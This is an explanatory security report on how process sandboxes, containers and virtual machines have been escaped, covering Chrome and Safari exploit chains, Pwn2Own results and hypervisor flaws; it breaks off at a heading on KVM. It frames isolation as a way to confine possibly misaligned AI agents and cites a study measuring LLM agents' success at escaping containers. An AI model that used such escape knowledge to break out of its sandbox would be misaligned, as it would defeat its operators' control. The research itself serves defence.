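# How well sandboxes, containers and virtual machines have held against determined attackers

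## What do sandboxes, containers and virtual machines promise, and what counts as a failure?

A sandbox is a restricted environment for running code that the operator does not trust. Browsers use sandboxes to run the code of web pages. Cloud companies use them to rent one physical machine to many customers, and developers of AI agents (programs in which a language model writes and runs commands on its own) use them to limit what those commands can reach. The usual ways to build a sandbox are process sandboxes, containers and virtual machines. Each sets up an isolation boundary, meaning both a line that confined code is not supposed to cross and the mechanism that enforces it.

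Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines promise to keep the code inside them from reaching the rest of the machine, whatever that code attempts. Chromium's *Sandbox*, the design document of the open-source project behind Google Chrome, tells developers to assume that sandboxed code is malicious almost from the moment it starts. Skilled attackers have tried to break such boundaries for many years, and their results bear on the newer question of whether the same boundaries would hold an AI agent whose goals diverge from those of its users.

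Sandboxes, containers and virtual machines all rest on the kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. An ordinary program must ask the kernel to open a file, send data or start another program, and this request is known as a system call. The three technologies differ in which code handles that request.

### How each technology handles a request to open a file

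**Process sandboxes.** Chrome runs the code of web pages in separate processes called renderers. On Windows, each renderer starts with almost no rights, so Windows blocks nearly every attempt it makes to open a file. A more privileged process, the broker, opens files for it. When a renderer tries to open a log file, for example, software inside the renderer intercepts the request and forwards it to the broker. The broker checks the file's path and the kind of access against a list of rules that cannot change while the renderer runs. If a rule allows the request, the broker opens the file and passes the result back.

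Hostile code can skip the interception and call Windows directly. The design allows for this, because interception only keeps ordinary code working, while security comes from Windows refusing forbidden calls. The boundary therefore holds if the broker applies its rules correctly to hostile input and the Windows kernel has no exploitable flaw in the calls the code can still make. The Chromium project acknowledges that a Windows bug that bypasses the normal security checks would defeat both the restrictions and the broker's policy.

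On Linux, Chromium's sandbox uses namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the system. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the renderer sees only an empty, read-only directory and no other processes, and it has no direct network access. A seccomp filter, a small program that the kernel runs at every system call, then allows or refuses the call. The sandbox can also pass a refused call to another process, as Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* explains. The filter has to list every call that the legitimate code needs, including calls made by third-party libraries, and Google Cloud points out that it helps little when the flaw is in a call on that list.

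**Containers.** A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but see only their own files, processes and network. It applies the same kernel features as the Linux process sandbox to a whole application. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021) traces how Docker, a widely used container system, sets one up. Without starting a second kernel, a component named runc uses the host kernel to create namespaces, which restrict what the container can see, and control groups, which cap the processor time and memory it can use.

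When a program in the container opens a file, the request goes straight to the host kernel, with no broker in between, and the kernel looks up the name in the container's own file tree and returns the file. Isolation therefore depends on the host kernel correctly handling every call the container can make, and on runc having set up the container without leaving any part of the host inside it. gVisor, a Google project that puts its own kernel between the container and the host, describes the confined program as "only one system call away from host compromise". The project has a rival design to promote, but its description of the architecture is accurate. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a preprint by two industry engineers, reports that the kernel version returned inside a container was identical to the host's. Until the host is patched, code in the container can therefore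 exploit any published kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger.

**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. The software that runs VMs and keeps them apart is called the hypervisor. The confined system is the guest, and the machine that runs it is the host. One common setup on Linux uses KVM and QEMU. KVM, a part of the host kernel, lets the guest's instructions run directly on the processor in a restricted mode. QEMU, an ordinary program on the host, simulates the disks, network cards and other devices. Each VM has its own QEMU process.

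In a virtual machine, the guest's own kernel answers the request to open a file. The host is not involved until the guest kernel needs data from its disk. Because the disk is simulated, using it causes a "VM exit", in which the processor suspends the guest and hands control to the hypervisor. QEMU then makes its own system call to read the matching part of a disk image, a file on the host, and puts the data where the guest can read it. An attacker who completely controls the guest kernel has still not crossed the boundary. The boundary holds only if the processor's virtualisation features, KVM and the simulated devices are all correct.

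### Attack surface

The attack surface is all the code and interfaces that confined code can try to misuse. For a container, it consists of the system calls and the virtual filesystems (files that the kernel generates to expose its state and settings), according to gVisor's *Safe Ride into the Dangerzone* (2024). For a VM, it is mainly the simulated devices, and van Rijn and Rellermeyer count more than 40 of these in QEMU. For a Chrome renderer, it is the broker's rules and whatever the operating system still lets the renderer call.

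Attack surface is hard to measure, and two studies using different metrics reached conflicting results. Andronchik and Lokhmakov loaded the same two Python libraries 100 times in each of five products and recorded which system calls reached the host kernel. Daytona, which uses ordinary containers, made 62 different calls, while Firecracker, a microVM (a virtual machine with very few simulated devices), made 13. Van Rijn and Rellermeyer, however, ranked ordinary containers near the top for isolation and found that "secure containers", which add a second kernel, caused more calls to the host. They concluded that the advantage of the extra kernel could come only from defence in depth, meaning the number of layers an attacker must break.

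Both counts come from well-behaved programs, but an attacker will choose whichever call is most useful. The number of system calls permitted is therefore more informative than the number these programs made. Firecracker's filter permits 55 system calls whatever the guest does, whereas the Daytona container ran with no filter. Even the number permitted is an imperfect guide because, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov stress, reachable kernel code is not necessarily exploitable.

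### Four outcomes that often pass for escapes

Strictly speaking, an escape means that an attacker inside the isolation boundary runs code or accesses data outside it. News reports and even technical papers use the word more loosely, for events that vary widely in severity.

The most serious failure is code execution on the host. QEMU's *Security*, the project's statement of what its users may rely on, defines a VM escape this way. An escape doesn't necessarily give the attacker control of the whole machine. A flaw in a simulated device gives the attacker control of the QEMU process, which on a well-run host has no administrator rights and can access little beyond the guest's own files. The attacker can then make system calls on the host, but needs another flaw to go further. Attackers therefore often need an exploit chain, which is several flaws used in sequence because none alone gives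 the access they want. Chromium also counts it as a sandbox escape if one confined process can tamper with another that runs under a different filter.

An attacker can steal data without running code outside the sandbox. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) counts a container escape as successful once an AI agent has read a particular file on the host. Data can also leak through a side channel, meaning through timing, power or shared hardware rather than a permitted interface. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) exploits the page cache, where a kernel keeps copies of recently used files, to extract information across containers and VMs. Intercepting system calls is not enough to prevent this, because gVisor intercepts them but does not necessarily make private copies of files stored on the host.

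A crash doesn't let an attacker run code or read data outside the sandbox, but it can still do damage. If code in a container crashes the kernel, it takes down the host and every other container there, because they all share that kernel. A guest that crashes its own QEMU process usually harms only itself. The QEMU project treats such a crash as a security flaw only if an unprivileged user in the guest could cause it. If only the guest's administrator could, the project treats it as an ordinary bug. The project doesn't usually treat excessive memory use as a security flaw either, although it can exhaust the host's memory, and leaves the precautions to whoever runs the machine.

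Confined code may also reach a forbidden network through a service it is allowed to use. Suppose an operator blocks the internet but lets a sandbox fetch software packages through an intermediary server. If the code inside makes that server contact some other address, it has reached the internet even though the kernel and the hypervisor worked as designed. gVisor's *Security Model* notes that an attacker does not need to gain privileges inside a container if the host offers an exploitable service over the network. This counts as an escape in the strict sense when the service hands over protected data or runs the attacker's code. Otherwise it is a failure of network policy, which a stronger hypervisor would not have prevented.

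### Zero-days, n-days and CVE numbers

A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before a fix is public. An n-day is a flaw that is already public, and usually fixed, but still present on systems whose operators have not installed the fix. Zero-days later become n-days. Exploiting an n-day takes less work because the attacker can start from the published fix instead of having to find the flaw.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and its arrival on the systems at risk. For the five products that Andronchik and Lokhmakov examined, the makers of the underlying isolation software generally had a fix ready on the day of disclosure. The products themselves took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt a fixed version.

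Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a shared catalogue of publicly known flaws. Each flaw has a number made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2024-21626. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, checked that entry in the US National Vulnerability Database. In this flaw, runc left a reference to a host directory open, which let a crafted container reach the host's files. Many entries have a severity score from 0 to 10. Rashidi cites two flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. One, scored 8.8, let untrusted project code run before the user had agreed to trust it. The other, scored 7.5, exposed data, including access keys.

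A flaw's CVE number and score don't show whether anyone has used it in a real attack. A short list of CVEs is also weak evidence of safety, partly because projects differ in which flaws they register. QEMU, for example, usually doesn't request a CVE number for low-severity flaws.

### Bug bounties and the Pwn2Own contest

A bug bounty is a software maker's standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws privately. Pwn2Own is a public contest with the same purpose, run by the Zero Day Initiative, an arm of the security company Trend Micro. Under the rules for the Berlin contest of May 2026, targets run fully patched operating systems, normally in their default configuration, and a contestant has three ten-minute attempts. The flaws must be unknown to the vendor, and the organiser may reduce the prize if the vendor already knew about them. Winners hand over the working exploit with a written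 explanation, and the organiser passes the details to the vendor.

The ten-minute limit applies only to running the exploit, which contestants prepare beforehand. In the virtualisation and container categories, an entry must start inside the guest or container and run code of the contestant's choosing on the host or, for VMs, in the hypervisor. An entry that only causes a crash does not win. Attacks on some components, such as 3D graphics acceleration in VMs, are not allowed.

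| Target | What the entry must achieve | Top prize |
|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome | Code execution inside the renderer | $75,000 |
| Google Chrome | Code execution and a sandbox escape | $175,000 |
| Docker Engine or containerd | From container to host | $60,000 |
| Firecracker | From microVM to host | $100,000 |
| KVM | From guest to host or hypervisor | $50,000 |
| VMware ESXi | From guest to host or hypervisor | $150,000 |
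| Microsoft Hyper-V Client | From guest to host or hypervisor | $250,000 |

These prizes are not a ranking of strength. KVM, a hypervisor, carries a smaller prize than Docker, and the prize for Firecracker rose because its developer, Amazon Web Services, co-sponsored the event (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*).

The organisers of the Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 hacking contest paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days over three days (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). Security Boulevard's *Hackers Earn $1.3 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) adds that eight attempts failed, including some on Firefox, Safari and VMware ESX, and that some teams could not enter because every time slot was taken. Another team broke VMware ESX and ran code in a neighbouring customer's VM, winning $200,000. A failed attempt therefore shows that one exploit did not work on the day, which is little evidence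 that the product is secure.

### Three kinds of evidence

Real attacks show that someone crossed a boundary in actual use and thought the result worth the effort, but the public record includes only attacks that defenders detected and disclosed. Contests and bounties show that skilled people can break a current, patched product, and roughly how large a reward it takes to make them try. Laboratory research shows that an attack works under stated conditions, and it can measure how often the attack succeeds.

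The categories overlap in practice. Childs notes that contestants demonstrated flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server at the 2025 contest and that attackers later exploited them in real attacks. Interpreting laboratory results requires particular attention to their starting conditions. Marchand and colleagues give an AI agent a command line inside a container, in most tasks with administrator rights there, and tell it to escape. They plant a known weakness in each of 18 test set-ups and run the container inside a VM, so an agent that escapes the container is still confined. Their success rates therefore measure how well an agent exploits a weakness known to be present, not how often real containers have one.

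## How are browser sandboxes escaped, and how often?

Chrome and Safari confine web pages to a renderer, so an attacker needs one flaw to take control of the renderer and at least one more to escape it. Researchers and spies have done both repeatedly since 2012. But defenders who catch a real attack often recover only part of the exploit chain, so the number of known escapes is a minimum.

### The layers between a web page and the machine

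In Chrome, the main process is the broker, and a separate GPU process does the drawing. The GPU process takes graphics commands from the renderer and passes them to the driver, the software that operates the graphics chip. Because it needs access to the driver, its sandbox is looser than the renderer's.

Safari divides the work in a similar way. Its renderer, a process named WebContent, runs page code separately from the process that draws the tabs and the address bar, as the security training firm 8kSec explains. WebContent could once use the graphics hardware directly, but Apple removed this access as part of several years of hardening, according to Beer (2023), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero. An attacker who wants to exploit a graphics driver on an iPhone now has to take over Safari's GPU process first.

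An attacker who controls a renderer can read the pages it displays, even without escaping the sandbox. Chrome used to let pages from different sites share a renderer, so an attacker who took over one could sometimes read a visitor's webmail. Site isolation, which Google switched on for nearly all desktop users in 2018, gives each site its own renderer. The main process also blocks each renderer from getting another site's cookies or stored data. On Android, Chrome applies site isolation more selectively to save memory. Site isolation reduces what an attacker can gain without escaping the sandbox, but it doesn't make the operating system harder to reach.

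Many attacks on the renderer begin in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. V8 speeds up pages by compiling their JavaScript into machine code while they run, and a compiler error can produce code that treats one type of data as another. Salvatore Gulizia reported such a flaw in August 2026, and attackers exploited it before Google released a fix. Gulizia wrote that the error let him read and write anywhere in the JavaScript heap, the memory where V8 keeps a page's objects (quoted in Help Net Security, *Google patches actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-85046)*, 2026).

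Google designed a newer defence, the V8 sandbox, on the assumption that attackers will get this far. It keeps the heap in a reserved region of memory and replaces the full addresses stored there with positions inside the region or indexes into a protected table. An attacker who corrupts an object should be unable to reach the rest of the renderer's memory. In 2024, Google began paying for reports of ways around the V8 sandbox, while it still considered the design unfinished.

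The V8 sandbox is a boundary within the renderer, while the operating system enforces a sandbox around the whole renderer. When Google writes that a flaw allows code execution "inside the sandbox", it means the attacker controls the renderer but has not escaped it. A complete attack that starts in V8 may therefore need a flaw in V8, a way out of the V8 heap, a way out of the renderer and a flaw in the kernel.

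### From the 2012 contests to Operation ForumTroll

Researchers first demonstrated complete exploit chains against Chrome at public contests in March 2012, during a security conference in Vancouver. The French company Vupen took over a Windows machine through Chrome at Pwn2Own but kept its sandbox escape secret, as the rules then allowed. Google had withdrawn its sponsorship of Pwn2Own over that rule and set up a rival contest, Pwnium, which required contestants to disclose everything. Google paid $60,000 for each of two chains there.

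One of the Pwnium winners, who used the name Pinkie Pie, combined six flaws. The other, Sergey Glazunov, combined errors in Chrome's logic, where the code runs as written but allows something its developers did not intend. His attack did not use memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program read or write memory it should not touch.

Thirteen years later, attackers used a logic error to escape Chrome's sandbox in an espionage campaign. In mid-March 2025 the Russian security company Kaspersky detected infections that began as soon as a victim clicked a link in an email. The emails were disguised as invitations to the Primakov Readings, a forum for scientists and experts, and went to media outlets and educational institutions in Russia. Kaspersky named the campaign Operation ForumTroll and attributed it to a state-sponsored group. In October it linked the attackers' tools to Dante,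 commercial spyware from the company formerly known as Hacking Team, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome Zero-Day Exploitation Linked to Hacking Team Spyware*.

The flaw behind the escape, CVE-2025-2783, involved handles, the numbers a Windows program uses to refer to things it has opened, such as files or other processes. Windows gives a few handle values a special meaning that depends on which program uses them. Chrome's code for passing messages between processes did not check for these values properly. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that a compromised renderer could exploit this to obtain handles it should not have had, and then run code in a more privileged process.

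Kaspersky's researchers were puzzled that the exploit got past the sandbox "without performing any obviously malicious or prohibited actions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori*. Windows was still enforcing its restrictions on the renderer. The flaw was in the code that passes requests and replies across the sandbox boundary. Any sandbox needs such code for the confined program to do useful work.

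Google released a fix on 25 March. Firefox's developers then looked for the same pattern in their own code and found it. Mozilla (2025) rated the Firefox flaw critical and published a fix two days after Google's. The two browsers were developed separately, but both contained much the same mistake about how Windows treats handles, which affected only their Windows versions.

Kaspersky never obtained the exploit that gave the attackers control of the renderer. To capture it, the company would have had to wait for another wave of attacks, leaving users exposed. Google's fix still broke the exploit chain, because the attackers could no longer get from the renderer to the rest of the machine. But they may have kept a working renderer exploit that they could later pair with a different escape.

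### Safari and the iPhone exploit kits

The public record of attacks on Safari comes mostly from iPhones. In April 2023 Google and Amnesty International discovered an exploit chain that attackers were delivering to selected targets through a malicious link, and Apple fixed the flaws on 7 April. Beer later analysed how the attackers got from WebContent into the GPU process. Apple had denied WebContent direct use of the graphics hardware, which added this step to the attack but did not prevent it.

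Apple fixed another way out of WebContent, CVE-2025-24201, in March 2025. The flaw was in WebKit, Safari's browser engine, and let malicious web content write outside its allotted memory. Apple had evidence that someone had used it against specific individuals on versions before iOS 17.2, which blocked the attack in December 2023. Apple called the March 2025 update a supplementary fix for that attack. The flaw itself had evidently stayed in the code for the 15 months between the two updates.

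In March 2026 Google published accounts of two iPhone exploit kits, Coruna and DarkSword. An exploit kit is a collection of ready-made exploits that an attacker can load onto a website.

DarkSword used six flaws to attack iOS 18.4 to 18.7, although an attack on any one phone needed only five. The table shows a single attack, as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes it.

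| Step | Where the flaw was | What the attacker gained | Exploited as a zero-day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safari's JavaScript engine (one of two flaws, depending on the iOS version) | Access to WebContent's memory | One of the two |
| 2 | The component that loads programs | Freedom to run chosen code in WebContent | Yes |
| 3 | ANGLE, a graphics library | Control of the GPU process | Yes |
| 4 | The kernel's memory management | Control of a system service with more rights | No |
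| 5 | The kernel's file handling | Control of the kernel | No |

Step 2 was necessary because Apple's processors cryptographically sign certain memory addresses, which stops an attacker from simply redirecting a program to other code. Steps 3 and 4 each crossed a sandbox. ANGLE, which Google develops and Safari also uses, translates a web page's graphics commands into commands for the device's own graphics software. It failed to check some values in a command, so the attacker could corrupt memory in the GPU process. That process also has limited rights, so the attacker needed a kernel flaw to get from there into a system service that handles media playback.

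Apple's layers of defence made DarkSword hard to build, but once it existed, different attackers could reuse it. From November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group saw three separate users, including a Turkish surveillance company and a suspected Russian espionage group, deploy it against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. One of the three made mistakes in the code that chose which exploit to send to each version of iOS, so the people running an attack can be much less skilled than those who wrote the exploits.

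The Coruna exploit kit spread the same way. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces it from a surveillance vendor's customer in February 2025 to the same suspected Russian group, which planted it on hacked Ukrainian websites that summer. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it on fake financial websites to steal cryptocurrency. Apple had fixed the newest WebKit flaw the kit exploited in January 2024, so by then the kit worked only on phones whose owners had not updated them for well over a year.

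The kit contained 23 exploits, which made up five complete chains for iOS versions released between 2019 and 2023. Only two of the 23 are labelled "WebContent sandbox escape", and both target iOS 16. On other versions the attackers presumably went straight from WebContent to the kernel, because a kernel flaw that the renderer can reach makes a separate escape unnecessary. Google Threat Intelligence Group could not match 11 of the exploits to a CVE number, so a count of iPhone escapes based on CVE lists would have missed nearly half of the kit, though the group cautions that its matches may change.

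Coruna's code stopped running if the phone was in Lockdown Mode, an optional Apple setting that turns off features attackers often exploit. The kit's developers may have lacked exploits that worked in that mode, or they may have wanted to avoid its users, who are cautious and more likely to report an attack.

### The escapes that came to light in 2025

Charrier and colleagues at Google Threat Intelligence Group tracked 90 zero-days in 2025. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of them, a much lower share than in 2021 and 2022. Every browser sandbox escape they examined from 2025 went through a component of the operating system or the graphics hardware, whereas in 2021 and 2023 attackers had used generic escapes that did not depend on one platform.

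Besides the ForumTroll flaw on Windows, they describe four cases:

- **Android's system software.** A compromised Chrome renderer could send a malformed notification to a system service. The Android Runtime, which runs the code of Android apps, mishandled it, and the attacker gained control of a service with system-level rights. The attack did not need a flaw in Chrome's broker.
- **Qualcomm graphics chips.** A page's graphics commands corrupted memory in Qualcomm's graphics library and gave the attacker control of Chrome's GPU process. The attackers combined this with a V8 flaw and a flaw in a Qualcomm driver.
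- **Mali graphics chips.** A similar error in the library for these chips, which many Android phones use, also led into the GPU process. The attackers then used a flaw in the Linux kernel.
- **Apple devices.** This was the ANGLE flaw that DarkSword used against Safari.

Three of the four went through graphics software. To offer 3D graphics, a browser has to pass complicated commands from untrusted pages to software that the chip maker wrote. The renderer's sandbox can't forbid this, because ordinary pages depend on it. Browser makers can only check the commands before they reach that software, which is how Google fixed the Mali case, by adding a check to ANGLE.

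The "not generic to the browser sandbox" finding suggests that attackers now have to tailor an escape to one operating system or one family of chips, which makes each exploit useful against fewer people. It does not show that browser code was free of fault. Windows behaved as designed in the ForumTroll case, and Google and Mozilla both had to correct their own message-passing code. ANGLE is also Google's code.

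Charrier and colleagues think the fall in browser zero-days suggests that hardening works, but they say researchers may also be seeing fewer exploits because attackers have become better at hiding them. Several of the cases above fit the second explanation. The ForumTroll links were personal to each victim and soon stopped working. One DarkSword user encrypted the exploits on their way to the phone, and another deleted crash reports afterwards. The other flaws in the Qualcomm chain have CVE numbers from 2023 and 2024, so attackers may have been using the escape long before it became public in 2025.

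However, researchers recovered more complete chains in 2025 than in earlier years, according to the same review. Better detection would tend to raise the count, so attackers hiding probably doesn't explain the whole decline. The available data are not enough to separate the two effects.

The 10% figure also depends on what counts as a browser flaw. Less than 10% of 90 is at most eight flaws. Other counts include eight exploited zero-days in Chrome alone, and DarkSword used at least one more in Safari's JavaScript engine, so the review must have put some of these flaws in other categories, possibly the graphics ones.

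### How many Chrome zero-days crossed the sandbox?

In 2025, Google fixed eight Chrome zero-days that attackers had exploited, according to International Business Times' *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026). It had fixed another eight by 9 November 2026, and Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026) still put the year's total at eight on 30 November.

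| What the flaw gave an attacker | 2025 | 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the renderer only | CVE-2025-5419, CVE-2025-6554, CVE-2025-10585, CVE-2025-13223 (all V8) | CVE-2026-2441 (page styling), CVE-2026-3910, CVE-2026-11645, CVE-2026-85046, CVE-2026-87491 (all V8), CVE-2026-125350 (XML) |
| A way out of the renderer | CVE-2025-2783 (message passing), CVE-2025-6558 and CVE-2025-14174 (graphics) | None confirmed; CVE-2026-5281 (graphics) is likely |
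| Data from another website | CVE-2025-4664 (page loading) | None |
| Not public | None | CVE-2026-3909 (Skia, a drawing library) |

The two uncertain entries for 2026 are in graphics code. One, CVE-2026-5281, is in Dawn, which gives web pages access to the graphics chip. Google has not described the attacks, but Kovacs (2026) points out in *Exploited Zero-Day Among 21 Vulnerabilities Patched in Chrome* that flaws of this type often serve as sandbox escapes. The other is in Skia, which draws text and images in more than one of Chrome's processes, so the flaw's location doesn't show which process the attackers took over.

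Ten of the 16 flaws gave an attacker control of only the renderer. Many of the attacks that used them may still have gone further, because spies who want the files or messages on a device have to leave the renderer to get them. When Google fixed CVE-2026-11645 in June, Kovacs (2026), in *Google Patches 5th Chrome Zero-Day Exploited in 2026*, judged that the attackers had probably combined it with a sandbox escape, although nobody had published details of the attacks.

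The missing escapes may also be on other companies' lists. The Android Runtime and Qualcomm flaws of 2025 both let attackers escape Chrome's renderer, but neither is among Chrome's eight zero-days because the faulty code belonged to Android and Qualcomm. Chrome's list therefore includes only the first step of some attacks and leaves out the escape.

Google received reports of several of the 2026 flaws weeks before it released fixes. Gulizia reported his V8 flaw on 4 August, and Google fixed it on 3 September. A researcher at Seoul National University reported CVE-2026-87491 on 6 August, and Google fixed it on 8 September, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026). CVE-2026-11645 was reported in late April and fixed in June. Google has not disclosed when the attacks began, so they may have started before or after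 the reports. Attackers can use a flaw as a zero-day until a fix is released, even if the developer already knows about it.

Google then distributes Chrome updates over days or weeks, and a new version takes effect only when the user restarts the browser. Infobae warns that someone who keeps Chrome open for days can remain exposed the whole time.

### Four logic bugs in Microsoft Edge

On the opening day of Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, Orange Tsai of the security company DEVCORE escaped the sandbox of Microsoft Edge and won $175,000. Childs reports that the exploit chained four logic bugs, so it didn't rely on memory corruption. Edge and Chrome share Chromium's code, including its sandbox, but it isn't clear from the published result whether the bugs were in that shared code or in Microsoft's additions.

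Tsai's result matters for one of the main plans for making browsers safer, which is to rewrite their risky parts in memory-safe languages such as Rust. These languages prevent most errors in which a program uses memory after freeing it or writes past the end of its allotted space. Such rewrites would have helped in 2025, when four of the five escapes that Charrier and colleagues describe involved memory corruption. But much of the faulty code belonged to phone and chip makers, and browser developers can't rewrite their drivers.

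Rewriting V8 in Rust would not rule out memory corruption, because V8's compiler produces new machine code for each page, and a compiler written in Rust can still produce incorrect code. Gulizia's flaw began as a compiler error of this kind and corrupted memory only when the page ran. The V8 sandbox addresses this problem more directly than a change of language would, because it tries to contain the damage after the corruption.

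A rewrite in a memory-safe language would do even less against a chain like Tsai's. Such languages prevent a program from misusing memory, but not from granting a request it should refuse. The main process in Edge or Chrome could make that mistake in Rust as easily as in C++. Glazunov in 2012 and the ForumTroll attackers in 2025 also relied on logic errors to escape. To prevent such errors, developers have to reduce what a renderer can request and examine how the remaining requests interact, including combinations in which each request looks harmless by itself.

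## How well have virtual machines held?

Researchers have broken out of virtual machines run by VMware's products, Oracle's VirtualBox, KVM and Xen, and at least one well-resourced group has very probably done so in real attacks. The public record of these escapes is shorter than the one for browsers. The attacker usually needed administrator rights in the guest, which a customer renting a cloud server already has. Sometimes the host also had to offer an optional feature.

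### Where hypervisors break

A simulated device is a program that reads whatever the guest sends it, and some of these programs imitate hardware that hardly anyone still uses. VENOM, which Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike disclosed in May 2015, was a flaw in QEMU's simulated floppy-disk controller. The controller stored incoming commands in a fixed-size block of memory and was supposed to return to the start of the block after each command. It didn't reliably return after two of the commands, so a guest could keep sending data until the data ran past the end of the block and overwrote other parts of QEMU's memory.

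VENOM, a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy drive controller, dated from 2004. Xen, KVM and VirtualBox had adopted the controller and shared the flaw, but VMware and Hyper-V used their own code and were not affected. Few guests needed a floppy drive by 2015, but many products added one to every new VM by default. Disabling the drive didn't always help, because an unrelated bug in QEMU and Xen left the controller's code reachable. When CrowdStrike published the flaw, it knew of no attacks that had used it.

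Hypervisors also offer services that no physical computer has, such as folders shared by guest and host and fast message channels between them. These make VMs more convenient, but they put code on the host that exists to accept requests from the guest. Chrome's message-passing code serves the same purpose, and the ForumTroll attackers escaped through it. The VMware flaws that attackers exploited before March 2025 included mistakes in a message channel and in the shared-folder feature.

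The hypervisor's core also has to manage memory. An ordinary kernel keeps page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into locations in physical memory. A guest kernel does the same, but its "physical" memory is only a portion of the host's, so its addresses need a second translation. Modern processors do most of that work in hardware. KVM can also do it in software, by keeping its own "shadow" copy of the guest's tables, and it uses this older code when a guest runs VMs of its own. This is called nested virtualisation, and it adds a layer of translation that the hardware can't handle alone.

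How much an attacker gains depends on which of these parts fails. VENOM gave control of the QEMU process, which a careful operator can confine further. KVM's memory management runs inside the host kernel, so a flaw there can give an attacker control of the entire machine, however tightly QEMU is restricted. Giving the VM fewer devices doesn't help either, so KVM flaws matter even to microVMs such as Firecracker.

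### Escapes at Pwn2Own since 2017

In March 2017 two Chinese teams carried out the first complete VM escapes at Pwn2Own, both against VMware Workstation, which runs VMs on a desktop computer. The table lists selected attempts from the 2017, 2025 and 2026 contests, including the failures.

| Year | Target | Result | Flaws used | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | VMware Workstation, starting from Adobe Flash in the guest | Took over the guest but did not escape | Four | $40,000 |
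| 2017 | VMware Workstation, starting from a web page in the guest | Escape | Three, one of them in Workstation | $105,000 |
| 2017 | VMware Workstation | Escape | Three, two of them in Workstation | $100,000 |
| 2025 | VMware ESXi | Escape | One | $150,000 |
| 2025 | VMware ESXi | Escape | Two, one already known from another entry | $112,500 |
| 2025 | VMware Workstation | Escape | One | $80,000 |
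| 2025 | Oracle VirtualBox | Escape | One | $40,000 |
| 2025 | Oracle VirtualBox | Failure | Not public | None |
| 2026 | VMware ESXi | Failure | Not public | None |
| 2026 | VMware ESXi, with code execution in a second VM | Escape | One | $200,000 |

The longest of the 2017 chains began with a malicious web page. The team from Qihoo 360 took over Microsoft Edge inside the guest, then the guest's Windows kernel, and then reached the host through memory that Workstation had failed to initialise. The demonstration took 90 seconds, and the team wouldn't say how long the research had taken (Childs, *The Results*, 2017). A day earlier, the same company had tried to reach the host from Adobe Flash. It gained full control of the Windows guest but did not complete the escape (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own 2017 Day Two Schedule and Results*, 2017).

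The other team, from Tencent, had to work from a guest without VMware Tools, VMware's helper software for guests, which Childs thought made the task even harder. CIO reported at the time that Tencent's chain also included a flaw in the guest's Windows kernel, because contestants had to start from an ordinary user account. A customer who rents a VM, or an AI agent with administrator rights in its sandbox, would not need that step.

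ESXi runs directly on server hardware, and many companies use it to host their VMs, so an escape from it is worth more than one from a desktop product. According to Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, nobody had broken ESXi at the Pwn2Own contest until May 2025, when Nguyen Hoang Thach of STAR Labs did so with a single integer overflow. An integer overflow occurs when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it and wraps round to a wrong value. The next day Corentin Bayet of Reverse Tactics also escaped ESXi, though one of the two flaws he used duplicated an earlier entry (Childs, 2025).

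Another entry in 2025 won $70,000 for escaping a VM and then exploiting Windows on the host. Childs doesn't name the hypervisor, but the scoring suggests it was VirtualBox. The team received nine points, which matches four for a VirtualBox escape plus five for a Windows kernel exploit on the host.

Thach escaped ESXi again in 2026 and also earned the cross-tenant bonus, which Zero Day Initiative pays when the attacker runs code inside a separate VM on the same host. This result is more informative than an ordinary win, which might mean control of only one confined process, because running code in a neighbour's VM defeats the separation that cloud customers pay for. Childs lists only one memory-corruption bug for the entire attack.

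Giuseppe Calì of Summoning Team had failed with his own exploit that afternoon, in a slot that began two and a half hours before Thach's. Both men targeted ESXi for the same bonus.

### The Hyper-V prize that nobody tried to win

A $250,000 prize for escaping Microsoft's Hyper-V went unclaimed in 2026, but this is little evidence of Hyper-V's strength, because the schedule that Childs published before the contest has no Hyper-V entry on any of the three days. Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin and Introducing an AI Category* lists the same prize for 2025, and Hyper-V was an eligible target as early as 2017.

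Nobody tried for the $50,000 KVM prize either. Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, won $5,000 in Berlin that week for gaining administrator rights on Red Hat Linux. He did not enter the KVM category, yet by 6 August he had published three separate KVM escapes. Anyone with a KVM escape had good reason to take it elsewhere, because Google's kvmCTF programme offers up to $250,000, five times the Pwn2Own prize.

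The lack of attempts on Hyper-V is somewhat better evidence than the lack of attempts on KVM, because Hyper-V carried the largest virtualisation prize at the contest. It suggests that few people had a working escape they were willing to give up for that money. But the target was Hyper-V on a Windows 11 computer, not Microsoft's cloud, and a team with a Hyper-V escape may have been among those that could not get a slot.

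### Three escapes from KVM in one summer

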